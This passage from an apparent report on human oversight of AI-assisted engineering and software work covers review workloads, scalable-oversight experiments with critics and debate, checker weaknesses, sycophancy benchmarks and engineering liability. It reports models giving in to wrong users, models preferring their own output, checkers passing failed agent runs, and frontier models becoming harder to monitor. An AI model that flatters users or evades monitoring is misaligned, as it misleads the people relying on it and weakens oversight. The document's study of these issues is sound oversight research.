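The rule's most practical weakness is that it assumes a company can always buy more expert time. In the summer of 2026, Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company about pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review before they go in. Of those asked, 56% said keeping up with the volume of reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly half (47%) said the changes they saw were too large about half the time or more, and 35% said that, equally often, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted.

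Those figures come from one company and record what people felt, but other evidence is consistent with them. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of almost 280,000 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code, and another study which found that many AI-generated pull requests got no review at all. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) describes a survey, funded by a company that sells debugging tools, which similarly concluded that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it.

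If authors produce 25% more changes and each takes about 12% more reviewing, total review work rises by roughly 40%, and few teams have hired 40% more reviewers. This is only a rough estimate because it multiplies results from different settings.

When expert hours are short, a job has to pass the rule and also save more per hour than the other jobs waiting. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an expert costs $150 an hour and has four hours left this week.

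| Job | p | d | L | Hours | Average saving | Saving per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the live customer database | 5% | 0.6 | $200,000 | 3 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| Change the refund rule | 10% | 0.8 | $20,000 | 1 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| Check the price program | 5% | 0.8 | $20,000 | 1 | $800 | $800 |
| Rebuild an internal dashboard | 20% | 0.8 | $500 | 1 | $80 | $80 |

Reviewing the database and the refund rule takes all four hours. The price program gets no review, although reviewing it would save more than five times what it costs. The dashboard comes last, even though it is the most likely to contain an error. If the agents produce twice as many jobs next week, even the refund rule might not be reviewed.

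People already ration their attention in roughly this way. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 57% said they now concentrated more on selected parts of a change, and 36% assessed the risk to decide how closely to look. Reviewers used to check less closely when a change came from a colleague who usually wrote good code. The colleague's record is now a less reliable guide, because reviewers can't tell whether the colleague has read the change. One reviewer said that every change needs the scrutiny an intern's would get.

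Software can help with the sorting if it measures the right thing. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) analysed 33,707 pull requests by agents and used simple features, such as file types and the size of the change, to predict which would take the most effort to review. The 20% that the model selected included 69% of the high-effort ones. This can save reviewers a lot of tedious work, but a change that takes little effort to review can still be dangerous. Such a model would probably rate a one-line change to a refund rule as low-effort, and people might approve it in a minute.

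Another approach is to have authors do more before anyone else reviews their changes. When Newman and colleagues asked developers which measures helped most, the most common choice was expecting authors to review their own work first (27% put it in their top two), followed by telling reviewers what the change is meant to do (26%). These were opinions, and the researchers did not measure whether such steps reduced errors. Self-review also depends on the author understanding the change, and 49% of developers said authors were now more often unable to explain or justify their changes, while 26% said this happened less often.

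*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of 19 experienced developers, found that they saved effort in similar ways, by concentrating on planning, turning repeated checks into reusable instructions, and handing some of the supervision to other agents. Writing a check down applies an expert's knowledge to jobs the expert will never see. This works for mistakes the expert already knows about, so experts should spend some of the saved time looking for new kinds.

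A team can also produce less. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 18% of respondents had used or seen a rule that blocks changes above a certain size or complexity. A team could also limit the high-risk changes its agents submit each week to the number its experts can properly check. Managers who bought the agents for speed may object, but a change to the refund rule can usually wait a few days.

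## Can AI tools make up for what a reviewer does not know?

AI tools can make up for part of what a reviewer does not know. They are good at finding errors visible in the work itself, such as a bug or an invented reference, but much worse at noticing that the work rests on a wrong assumption about the site or the client. A reviewer without subject knowledge also has trouble telling when the tool is wrong.

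### Supervising a system that knows more than you do

Scalable oversight is the general problem of supervising AI systems that may be better than their supervisors at most of the skills a task needs. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports an early experiment on this problem using sandwiching, a design Cotra proposed in 2021.

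The researchers pick a task at which the model is better than non-experts but worse than experts. The non-experts use the model to do the task as well as they can, without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. In the floor beam example, site managers would use an assistant to decide whether the calculation was right, and structural engineers would then grade their decisions. If non-experts can do nearly as well as experts this way, the same method might work on a future model that is better than any expert.

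Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using multiple-choice questions with known answers, so they didn't need experts to grade. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from school to professional level, people scored 57% alone and 75% after questioning a chatbot that scored at most 66% by itself. Experts would score an estimated 90%, so questioning the chatbot closed a little over half of the gap between unaided people and experts.

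The true benefit may be smaller than measured. The MMLU result comes from only four people, because the researchers left out a fifth participant who scored 84% unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which real supervisors don't get to do. Even when the group's combined confidence was highest, 19% of its answers were wrong.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on MMLU questions when they exchanged more than one message with the model. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. That works as long as people can answer questions the model can't, but it involves little checking of the model's answers, and it will help less as models become able to answer more questions.

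In an experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to a model that was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by copying its answers. In a second experiment, 106 freelancers spent about 20 minutes per question checking a model's answer online. The model also gave half of them a list of things to look up. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten people who used the web but no AI also scored 73%.

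The online research made the freelancers more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. Experience in medicine, law or invented languages made no significant difference, though the researchers recorded it only as a yes or no. Both experiments used models from 2023, but a better model would not stop people from noticing mainly what supports an answer they have already seen.

### A second model as critic

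A critic is a model that reads the task and the answer, quotes passages that may be wrong and explains why. This can help because people often find it easier to understand an error than to discover one. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "safedir". The program checked only that the file's path began with that name, so it would also open files in a folder called "safedir-old". Many people who would not have thought of this can see the problem once a critic points it out.

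In a study by McAleese and colleagues, OpenAI paid contractors to hide bugs in code that ChatGPT had written. Its critic model, CriticGPT, found many more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. The researchers thought this was mainly because people wrote shorter reviews, and secondly because they lacked some relevant knowledge, for example of a particular code library. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. Reviewers who started from its comments and edited them caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer that did not exist.

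Critics have improved a great deal since then. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers in *Nature* and related journals. They judged 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms to be correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised points that no human reviewer had made. The AI reviewers were especially good at tedious work, such as reading the authors' code, checking statistics and comparing one section with another.

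Of GPT-5.2's criticisms, 14% were wrong or unclear, compared with 8% for the best human reviewers, and someone has to identify them. The expertise this takes depends on the mistake. Claude Opus 4.5 criticized a paper on air pollution for not correcting a known bias, although the paper described the correction in detail. Anyone who searched the paper could catch that mistake.

A review generated by GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not giving outsiders enough detail to repeat the analysis. The criticism was accurate, but physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, normally keep such material within their own collaborations. Only someone who knew the field could tell that the criticism didn't matter. The weakness the scientists mentioned most often was failure to account for a field's norms.

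Reviewers with some knowledge can also get more out of a critic. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) cites research in which models often failed to find an error in a chain of reasoning but could correct it once told where it was. An engineer who points to the line about the beam's ends may therefore get the right answer from an assistant that had missed the problem.

### Two models arguing before a judge

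In a debate, two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge, usually a person, decides which is right. The opposing debater has a strong incentive to point out the flaw in a wrong answer, so the judge doesn't have to find it.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) describes an early test in which the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate and 60% without one, according to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024). However, these judges lacked a text rather than a skill, so the result may not carry over to a reviewer who has all the drawings for a design but can't follow the mechanics.

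Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied a situation closer to the supervisor's. They asked 507 people questions on scientific and technical topics that few non-specialists know, such as whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. Each person chose one of two answers, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. Another group heard from a single adviser, which argued for the right answer in some cases and the wrong one in others.

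| Method | Correct before | Correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Single adviser | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, then a group discussion | 52% | 62% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 46% | 65% |

The gains from plain debate and from the weighted vote are too large to be explained by chance, but 58% is not far above guessing. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, which kept starting scores low. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements reached that level.

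The comparison with a single adviser is also biased towards debate, because the researchers told the adviser which side to take. An ordinary assistant gives its own best answer, which is usually right. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had worked better than showing human judges a modern model's own answer. Carro and colleagues did not make that comparison either.

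There is some evidence that reading arguments for both answers helps people when the model is wrong. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people who read such arguments before questioning the model were no more accurate overall, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. A supervisor might accept a slower method for that benefit alone, although the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

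Replacing the human judge with a weaker model is risky. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%, but it lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 72% to 48%. A method that works today may also stop working as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods in which debate did best, but all four succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

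None of these experiments properly compared experts with novices as judges, so we don't know who gains more from a debate. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of 20 professionals, found that experts more often broke tasks down, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often copied, delegated and reviewed superficially. If novices treat a critic's comments the same way, they will benefit least from such tools, even though they need them most.

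### Scientists checking answers about their own papers

Even experts miss errors they aren't looking for. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026) tested ten NASA scientists with 10 to 45 years of research experience. Each scientist chose three of their own papers and wrote 12 questions about them for an assistant to answer. The scientists first commented freely on the answers, then went through a checklist based on a schema that sorts 20 kinds of error into seven groups.

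The table shows how many of the ten scientists noted some of these errors. The last column counts only what they reported in the second part, so a low number there doesn't mean the checklist made anyone worse.

| Error in the answer | Unaided | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreted the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Missed the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Misunderstood the question | 8 | 1 |
| Got details wrong | 8 | 2 |
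| Left out references | 2 | 3 |
| Invented page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Invented citation details | 1 | 8 |

Before seeing the checklist, hardly anyone noticed invented citation details, and one scientist noticed only because the assistant had got the scientist's own name wrong. The paper's table shows eight scientists finding such errors with the checklist, while its text names five, but either figure is a large increase.

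The scientists needed little help spotting errors that required knowledge of the subject. One asked how diffractive optics, which bend light using very fine patterns, are made. The assistant described their properties instead, and almost everything it wrote was true. The checklist mainly added clerical checks, which a novice could do just as well by looking up each reference. But a novice with the same checklist would struggle to tell whether an answer had missed a paper's main point.

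AI developers and subject experts notice different things. While the schema was being developed, a model developer said that one answer about testing a set of microphones lacked detail. The expert saw that it left out the main early test, from which the team had learned most of its lessons.

The study had no control group that only reread the answers, so part of the improvement may come from rereading. The answers came from Mixtral 8x7B, a small and old model, so current assistants probably make fewer of these errors.

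### Truss problems and a user who is wrong

A truss is a framework of straight bars, like those in many roofs and bridges. *TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 200 truss problems from statics, the study of forces on structures that don't move. The models solved between 64.5% and 97% of them. They were more reliable at finding an error planted in a student's worked solution. Depending on the model and the type of error, they recognised that the solution was wrong and named the faulty step in 90.4–100% of cases. GPT-5.6 Luna, which solved the fewest problems, still found 91% of the errors of one type.

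The researchers call these detection rates an upper bound. Each solution was neatly typed in numbered steps and contained a single error, nearly always in step 1 or 2. The errors also conflicted with information in the problem. The error in the floor beam's end connections would be much harder to catch, because the engineer's request never mentioned them.

The models differed much more when a user was wrong. In this test the student's solution was correct, but the student insisted that it wasn't, claimed that friends, the professor and the textbook all disagreed with it, and demanded to know where the mistake was. Giving in to such pressure is called sycophancy. On problems they had solved themselves, Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6% of the correct solutions and GLM-5.3-Flash rejected 50%. Skill at solving problems was a poor predictor of how often a model would confirm a correct solution. GPT-5.6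 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The researchers did not also ask about the correct solutions in neutral words, so pressure may not explain every rejection.

An assistant that gives in when users disagree with it harms novices most, because they are more often wrong in those disagreements. If, hypothetically, an expert is right in 90 of 100 disagreements and a novice in 30 of 100, an assistant that always gives in leaves the expert with 10 wrong answers and the novice with 70. An expert can also settle the question by doing the calculation, whereas a novice may take the assistant's agreement as independent confirmation.

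Beginners may not realise how easily they could miss an AI tool's mistakes. In a survey of an introductory statics course at Boston University, 84% of students said they could judge whether an AI-generated solution was correct.

The benchmark did not test the most dangerous case for a supervisor, where the user insists that wrong work is right. Apostolakis and colleagues cite research in which a user's suggested answer shifted a model's accuracy by up to 15 percentage points. An engineer who wants an independent check should therefore start a new session and ask for the result without suggesting an answer.

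### What tests and proofs leave out

An automatic test runs a program and compares the result with what somebody said it should be. A formal proof shows by logic that a program meets a written specification in every case the specification covers, and a checking program confirms each step. A proof can therefore rule out errors that no number of tests would find.

But a proof covers only what somebody specified. A company might prove that the doors of a lift never open while the lift is moving. If nobody specified that the lift must also be level with a floor, the program could satisfy the proof and still open the doors when the lift has stopped between floors. An AI tool can write the proof and may well suggest the missing requirement, but someone who knows lifts has to decide whether the list of requirements is complete.

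Apostolakis and colleagues faced the same difficulty when they prepared their truss problems. Two programs solved each truss by different methods, and the answers had to agree to within 0.0001. A person still reviewed every problem to confirm that the text and drawing gave enough information and that the answer matched the source or what the problem's author intended. If someone had entered the wrong supports, both programs would have used them and produced the same wrong answer.

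On less precise tasks, such as finding something on a website, it is hard even to tell whether an agent has succeeded. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) compared the automatic checkers in existing benchmarks with its own, more carefully designed checker. The existing checkers passed more than 20% of the runs that the new one failed.

In the same study, an AI agent designed a checker. It reached about 70% of a human expert's quality in 5% of the time. When it started from the expert's best version, it still found improvements. This suggests a sensible division of work in which an expert decides what the checker should look for and an agent refines the checker.

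### Checkers that miss the same things

AI reviewers tend to repeat one another. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of the pairs from two human reviewers. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that a human reviewer did.

People can share blind spots too. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked 15 experts to predict which of two versions of a web page would do better with real visitors. The experts mostly agreed with each other but were right only 48.5% of the time, no better than guessing. A standard formula estimates how many independent opinions such a group is worth:

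independent opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges, and ρ measures how closely their answers match, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 15 experts and ρ = 0.54, the result is:

15 / (1 + 14 × 0.54) ≈ 1.8

The 15 experts therefore counted for fewer than two independent experts, and the 16 votes from AI models counted for about two independent votes. This may be an extreme case, since a page's appearance is a poor guide to what visitors will do. But assistants trained on similar textbooks could also share mistakes.

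Using different models helps somewhat. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, discussion among seven AI judges drawn from several models raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while discussion among seven copies of one model brought no gain. Epoch AI found that models prefer their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to let a model check itself.

Someone also has to check the AI tool's assessments. *EduPanel* (2026) planted errors in an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, and experts caught 44% of them but also objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

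### What can be automated now

Software can already take over a good deal of expert review, especially the parts that people find boring and do badly. The table divides the work on a typical engineering or software job.

| Part of the review | What software can do | What a person still has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | Recalculate every figure and check the units | Whether the formula suits this structure |
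| Code and statistics | Find bugs, weak methods and contradictions | Which of the findings matter here |
| References | Check that each source exists and the details match | Whether a clause applies to this job |
| Tests and proofs | Write and run them | What the client would count as a failure |
| Commands | Block most dangerous ones, more reliably than people approving prompts | Which folder holds the only copy of the data |

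The right-hand column mostly lists facts that are missing from the files. A warehouse and a hospital might order the same floor, but the hospital may plan to put a ten-tonne scanner on it. An assistant can't infer that plan from the drawings alone.

AI tools can still help by generating questions. In the Buildrix study, an AI reviewer's questions turned incomplete requests into usable ones. A less experienced supervisor could likewise use an assistant to list what to find out before approving the work. The supervisor would then have to put those questions to someone who knew the building, and recognise when an answer was too vague to rely on.

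## Who is answerable when an engineer relies on an LLM?

The engineer who seals a piece of work answers for it, even if an LLM assistant did most of it. US licensing boards and professional societies broadly agree on this, but they differ on how closely the engineer has to be involved. Software engineers usually have no licence, so companies mostly decide for themselves who must approve what.

### Licences, seals and responsible charge

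Each US state licenses engineers through its own board. Applicants need suitable education and experience and must pass exams, and the board can discipline engineers once they are licensed. Many engineers, particularly in manufacturing, work without a licence, but projects such as bridges and water systems generally need a licensed engineer.

A licensed engineer marks finished drawings, calculations and reports with a seal, which is a stamp or digital equivalent that identifies the engineer. By using it, the engineer in effect declares that they were in responsible charge of the work. NCEES, the national council of the state licensing boards, defines responsible charge in its model law as direct control and personal supervision of engineering work.

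*Responsible Charge*, a position statement by the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), requires the engineer to take an active part from conception to completion and to make the engineering decisions personally or through people under his or her direction. Someone who only reviews the drawings afterwards, with no part in the design, is not in responsible charge.

These rules developed around human subordinates. Until May 2024, engineers in North Carolina could take responsible charge only of an employee's work, according to North Carolina Construction News' *Law*. The board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, require further education or require a new exam, according to an ethics course on the state's rules by its transport department, NCDOT (2026). A client who loses money may also sue.

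### Case 24-2: one engineer, two reviews

NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular situations. These opinions are advice to the profession and cannot revoke a licence. In September 2025, the engineering newsletter PE Matters (2025) listed Case 24-2 among the new opinions.

The case, NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, concerns an experienced environmental engineer whose client wanted a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure. The report included data from the same site, which the engineer had been observing for over a year. A mentor who used to check the engineer's reports had recently retired. The engineer used AI for both jobs, including newly released drafting software the engineer had never tried.

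The client thought the report needed only minor edits, but found that the design documents had misaligned dimensions and lacked key safety features required by local regulations.

| Issue | What the engineer did | The board's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Checked key facts against journal articles, searched for copied wording and edited the text | The checking was good enough, but the report lacked technical citations |
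| Design documents | Gave them a cursory review and adjusted some details to suit the site | Unethical, because the engineer did not maintain responsible charge |
| Confidentiality | Put the client's information into the AI tool without permission | Unethical |
| Disclosure | Did not tell the client about the AI | No duty to do so unless the contract requires it |

The board said that the engineer was not incompetent. It contrasted the case with an older one, in which an engineer bought a CD-ROM that promised point-and-click design of any construction project and began offering services with no experience in the field. The engineer in Case 24-2 had the expertise to do the work and presumably knew that safety regulations applied, but did not check the drawings carefully enough to see what was missing.

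The engineer was equally competent for both jobs, and the main difference was how thoroughly they checked the AI tool's work. The case isn't an experiment, and the tool may have been worse at drawings than at prose. But the case illustrates how little a reviewer's knowledge helps when the review is superficial.

Even if the engineer had spent two days checking the finished drawings and found every missing feature, that might not have satisfied NSPE either. The drawings would have been much safer, but NSPE's definition also requires involvement in the design. The board compares an AI tool to an intern. The engineer should set guidelines and constraints first, then question the output and accept it only after understanding it.

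An engineer who tells an agent which regulations apply, questions its assumptions and chooses between its proposed layouts has probably supervised it enough. Typing "design the pumping station" on Friday and opening the drawings on Monday probably isn't enough, because finished drawings don't show many of the decisions behind them. A drawing shows the size of a floor beam, for example, but it may not show that the assistant chose that size by assuming the beam's ends were fixed.

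The board's reasoning on confidentiality is less convincing. It treated entering information into an "open-source" AI tool much like making it public. But "open-source" describes the terms for using and changing a program. An engineer can run an open-source model on an office computer without sending the data anywhere, whereas a commercial chatbot normally sends each request to the company's servers. An engineer therefore needs to find out where the data will go, and get the client's consent before sharing it.

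The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. In the discussion, the board argues that the engineer should have acknowledged using AI because it had shaped the documents so much. In its formal conclusion, the board finds no such duty, though it recommends considering disclosure when AI plays a significant role. Telling the client would have been sensible here anyway, since the client had already remarked that the report seemed to have two authors.

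### Must the engineer be able to do it without AI?

In July 2025, the state licensing board, the North Carolina Board of Examiners for Engineers and Surveyors, approved more detailed instructions in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services*. The board tells engineers not to use AI on a project unless they already have the necessary education and experience. For example, a road engineer who isn't qualified to design dams can't rely on an assistant to make up for that.

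Engineers should also give the AI only data they have verified, and keep full records of the inputs, the methods, their assessment of the tool and how they validated the results. They must be able to reproduce the output without any AI program.

Taken literally, this last requirement can't be met when engineers use agents. Suppose an agent works through 5,000 layouts for the steel frame of a warehouse overnight, designing the bracing and connections for each one individually. If an engineer needed two hours per layout, repeating the work would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

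Engineers have had a milder version of this problem for decades, since nobody solves by hand the thousands of equations in a computer model of a tall building. The guidelines allow this because they exclude only AI programs and call for engineers to be able to reproduce the output, not to do so every time. But that ability doesn't protect the public if reproducing the output would take five years.

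The engineer can, however, check the one layout the agent recommends, using ordinary structural software and some hand calculations to work out the loads, find the most heavily stressed parts and confirm that they are strong enough. This would take perhaps a day or two. It doesn't prove that the frame is the cheapest of the 5,000, but a mistake about that would cost the client money without endangering anyone. The engineer could also look at a few rejected layouts to see whether the agent's comparison was reasonable.

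Another person should be able to reproduce the finding that a warehouse frame can carry its loads, but it would be strange to demand an exact copy of the LLM's output. An LLM may give different answers to the same request, just as two good engineers would design different frames for the same warehouse.

NCEES's own position statement is easier to apply to agents. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reprints it in full. The statement requires engineers to check AI output independently before using it. It also calls for verifiable results with clear documentation of the methods, data and assumptions, but doesn't require anyone to reproduce the output.

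North Carolina's requirement is still a useful test of competence. Someone who could not design a single steel frame without AI could not review one expertly either. A workable version would require the engineer to be able to do this kind of work unaided and to have independently checked every result on which safety depends. If the agent's work is too large or too obscure to check this way, the engineer should not seal it.

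The demand for full records has a similar problem. Software can log everything an agent does, but the log shows little of what the engineer thought. For the floor beam, a more useful record would be a short note that the assistant assumed fixed ends, that the drawings show simple bolted connections, and that the engineer therefore recalculated the moment as 45 kNm. The log would still help if someone later needed to find out what the agent had changed.

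### What changed in 2026

Professional bodies gave engineers more advice in 2026, but there is little sign of new binding rules. NCEES (2025) had announced its position statement the year before. Idaho's board sent the statement to engineers in January 2026 and reported a noticeable national increase in the use of AI to generate plans and technical analyses. The board also said that the statement was not part of Idaho law or rule.

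The statement asks state boards to develop their own guidelines or rules. Progress seems slow, judging by NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the papers for its annual meeting in August. None of the 96 motions had AI in its title, but most titles gave only the number of the rule to be amended. The education committee suggested a course on keeping responsible charge when using AI, and a "living AI databank" of what each state allows. The databank would probably be very helpful to engineers licensed in several states.

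NCEES also has to deal with people who use engineers' seals without authorization. Its president-elect warned of criminals using AI to steal engineers' identities. One of its committees described contractors on freelance websites who put real engineers' names and seals on work those engineers had never seen. A client who relies on a seal should therefore confirm with the engineer that it is genuine.

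The fullest new guidance is *Leading Through AI Risk*, published in August 2026 by the ACEC Research Institute, the research arm of the American Council of Engineering Companies. The institute interviewed 21 people, including engineering executives, public clients, insurers, lawyers and licensing officials. They agreed that responsibility stays with the firm and its licensed engineers. One public client did not mind whether engineers used AI and said, "I care whether the answer is right."

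Licensing officials told the institute that engineers must stay involved throughout the work and know enough to evaluate the AI's analysis independently. Lawyers and insurers said a wrong answer from an AI tool becomes a legal problem when it influences a decision without proper review. The interviewees generally wanted engineers to record which assumptions they accepted or rejected, and why, rather than document every exchange with the tool.

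The institute chose its interviewees for their experience, so 21 similar opinions don't show what the whole profession thinks or how a court would rule. But the interviews do point to changes in contracts that firms should prepare for. Some public clients have begun adding AI clauses on matters such as disclosure, confidentiality and prior approval. A clause requiring disclosure would override the conclusion in Case 24-2 that engineers need not disclose their use of AI.

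The other change could hurt firms that avoid AI altogether. The institute expects that people may one day ask why a firm did not use an AI-assisted review. If such tools routinely catch a certain kind of mistake, a firm that missed one without using them may struggle to argue that it took reasonable care.

The American Society of Civil Engineers had already taken a similar position on responsibility in a July 2024 policy, which states that AI cannot replace the professional judgement of a licensed engineer (ASCE, 2024). In Canada, Engineering Dimensions, the magazine of Ontario's engineering regulator, likewise tells engineers to balance progress with responsibility, though its articles do not necessarily represent the regulator's policy.

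### What the EU requires of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

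The high-risk class includes certain listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity, and software that screens job applicants. It also includes AI safety components in some regulated products, such as lifts. The Act originally set a start date of 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for the products. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

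An assistant that helps an engineer choose a floor beam or writes code for a web shop would not normally count as high-risk. Responsible charge, by contrast, depends on the engineering work rather than the kind of software, so a US engineer has the same duty whether a wrong bending moment came from an LLM, a spreadsheet or a colleague.

### Software and the Amazon dispute

Most programmers have no licence and no seal. If one approves a faulty change, the employer may discipline the programmer and customers may sue the company, but no licensing board can stop them from writing software elsewhere. NSPE argues that people who design, develop, deploy or oversee AI systems with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers, although the law does not require this.

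Companies therefore write their own approval rules, which outsiders may find hard to discover. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that AI-assisted changes had contributed to outages at Amazon's online shop, and that senior engineers would have to sign off such changes. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) summarises the dispute. Four serious incidents had hit the shop within a week, and one kept customers from checking out for about six hours.

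According to the *Financial Times*, an internal document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before staff were to discuss it. CNBC reported that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, wrote in a note that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. He announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop.

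Amazon denied much of this. It said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It said only one incident involved AI at all, in which an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also pointed out that the *Financial Times* had corrected some of its first claims.

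These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Treadwell's "controlled friction" could have meant extra checks on all critical changes rather than a special rule for AI users. Amazon could also be right that AI did not write the faulty code, even if bad advice from an AI tool helped cause an outage. But the company also called the cause of that incident "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with its own description. The public evidence does not show how much AI contributed to the other incidents.

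A senior sign-off could have prevented the incident Amazon described only if the senior engineer had known that the wiki page was out of date or had asked where the advice came from. A junior engineer who had worked on that system the week before might have been a better reviewer. Several people also shared responsibility, including the engineer who took the advice and whoever should have updated or removed the page. Amazon acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than it should have.

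Amazon gave a similar explanation for an earlier interruption, in December 2025, to a tool that its cloud customers use to track spending. It attributed the incident to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with manual work. Even so, it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Peer review makes sense whatever the cause, since a second person may notice excessive access whether a human or an agent is about to use it.

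### Does the reviewer have control, or only the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact of a crash.

This could easily happen to someone who supervises agents. Suppose a firm's agents produce 40 designs a week, and each takes four hours to review properly. Reviewing them all would take 160 hours, but the firm has one engineer to do it, who works 40 hours a week. If the engineer seals all 40 and one fails, the firm can produce the signed form and blame the engineer for carelessness, even though the firm decided how many designs there would be and how many people would check them.

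A common reply is that clear liability makes people check properly. An engineer who could lose a licence has a strong reason to check the drawings and a good excuse for telling an impatient manager to wait. If no one person were responsible, each might assume that someone else had checked. This is a serious argument. The fact that 1,053 testers mostly approved a dangerous command does not refute it, because they had nothing to lose.

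There is also little evidence that liability is enough to ensure adequate review. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, high stakes did not seem to make developers review an agent's actions more closely. Those developers may not have been personally liable, though, and a fair test would need licensed engineers reviewing work under their own seals. Fear of liability also can't give reviewers the knowledge they lack or another 120 hours a week.

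Liability probably works best when whoever controls the engineer's workload is also liable. If only the engineer pays for a mistake, the firm gains by sending more designs than the engineer can check. If the firm pays too, it has a reason to hire another reviewer or slow the agents down.

The requirement of responsible charge already partly addresses Elish's objection. North Carolina's rules require the engineer to have authority to change or reject the work, both during the project and at the end. An engineer without that authority must not seal the work. But a board usually learns of a nominal reviewer only after something has gone wrong, and then it disciplines the engineer who signed.

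A firm can look for the problem earlier by counting how many designs its engineers sent back last year and checking what happened to the deadline each time. If an engineer has sealed 2,000 designs without rejecting one, the agents may be excellent, but the firm should find out whether the engineer had the time and authority to reject a design.

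## Does relying on assistants erode the expertise that supervision needs?

Relying on an assistant can keep beginners from learning what they need to know to supervise it, especially if they ask it for finished work. It is much less clear whether experienced people lose skills they already have, and the most direct studies have conflicting results.

### The argument from automated plants

The concern is much older than LLMs. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described what happens to industrial plant operators when computers take over routine control. Designers automate what they can and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the computer and taking over when something goes wrong.

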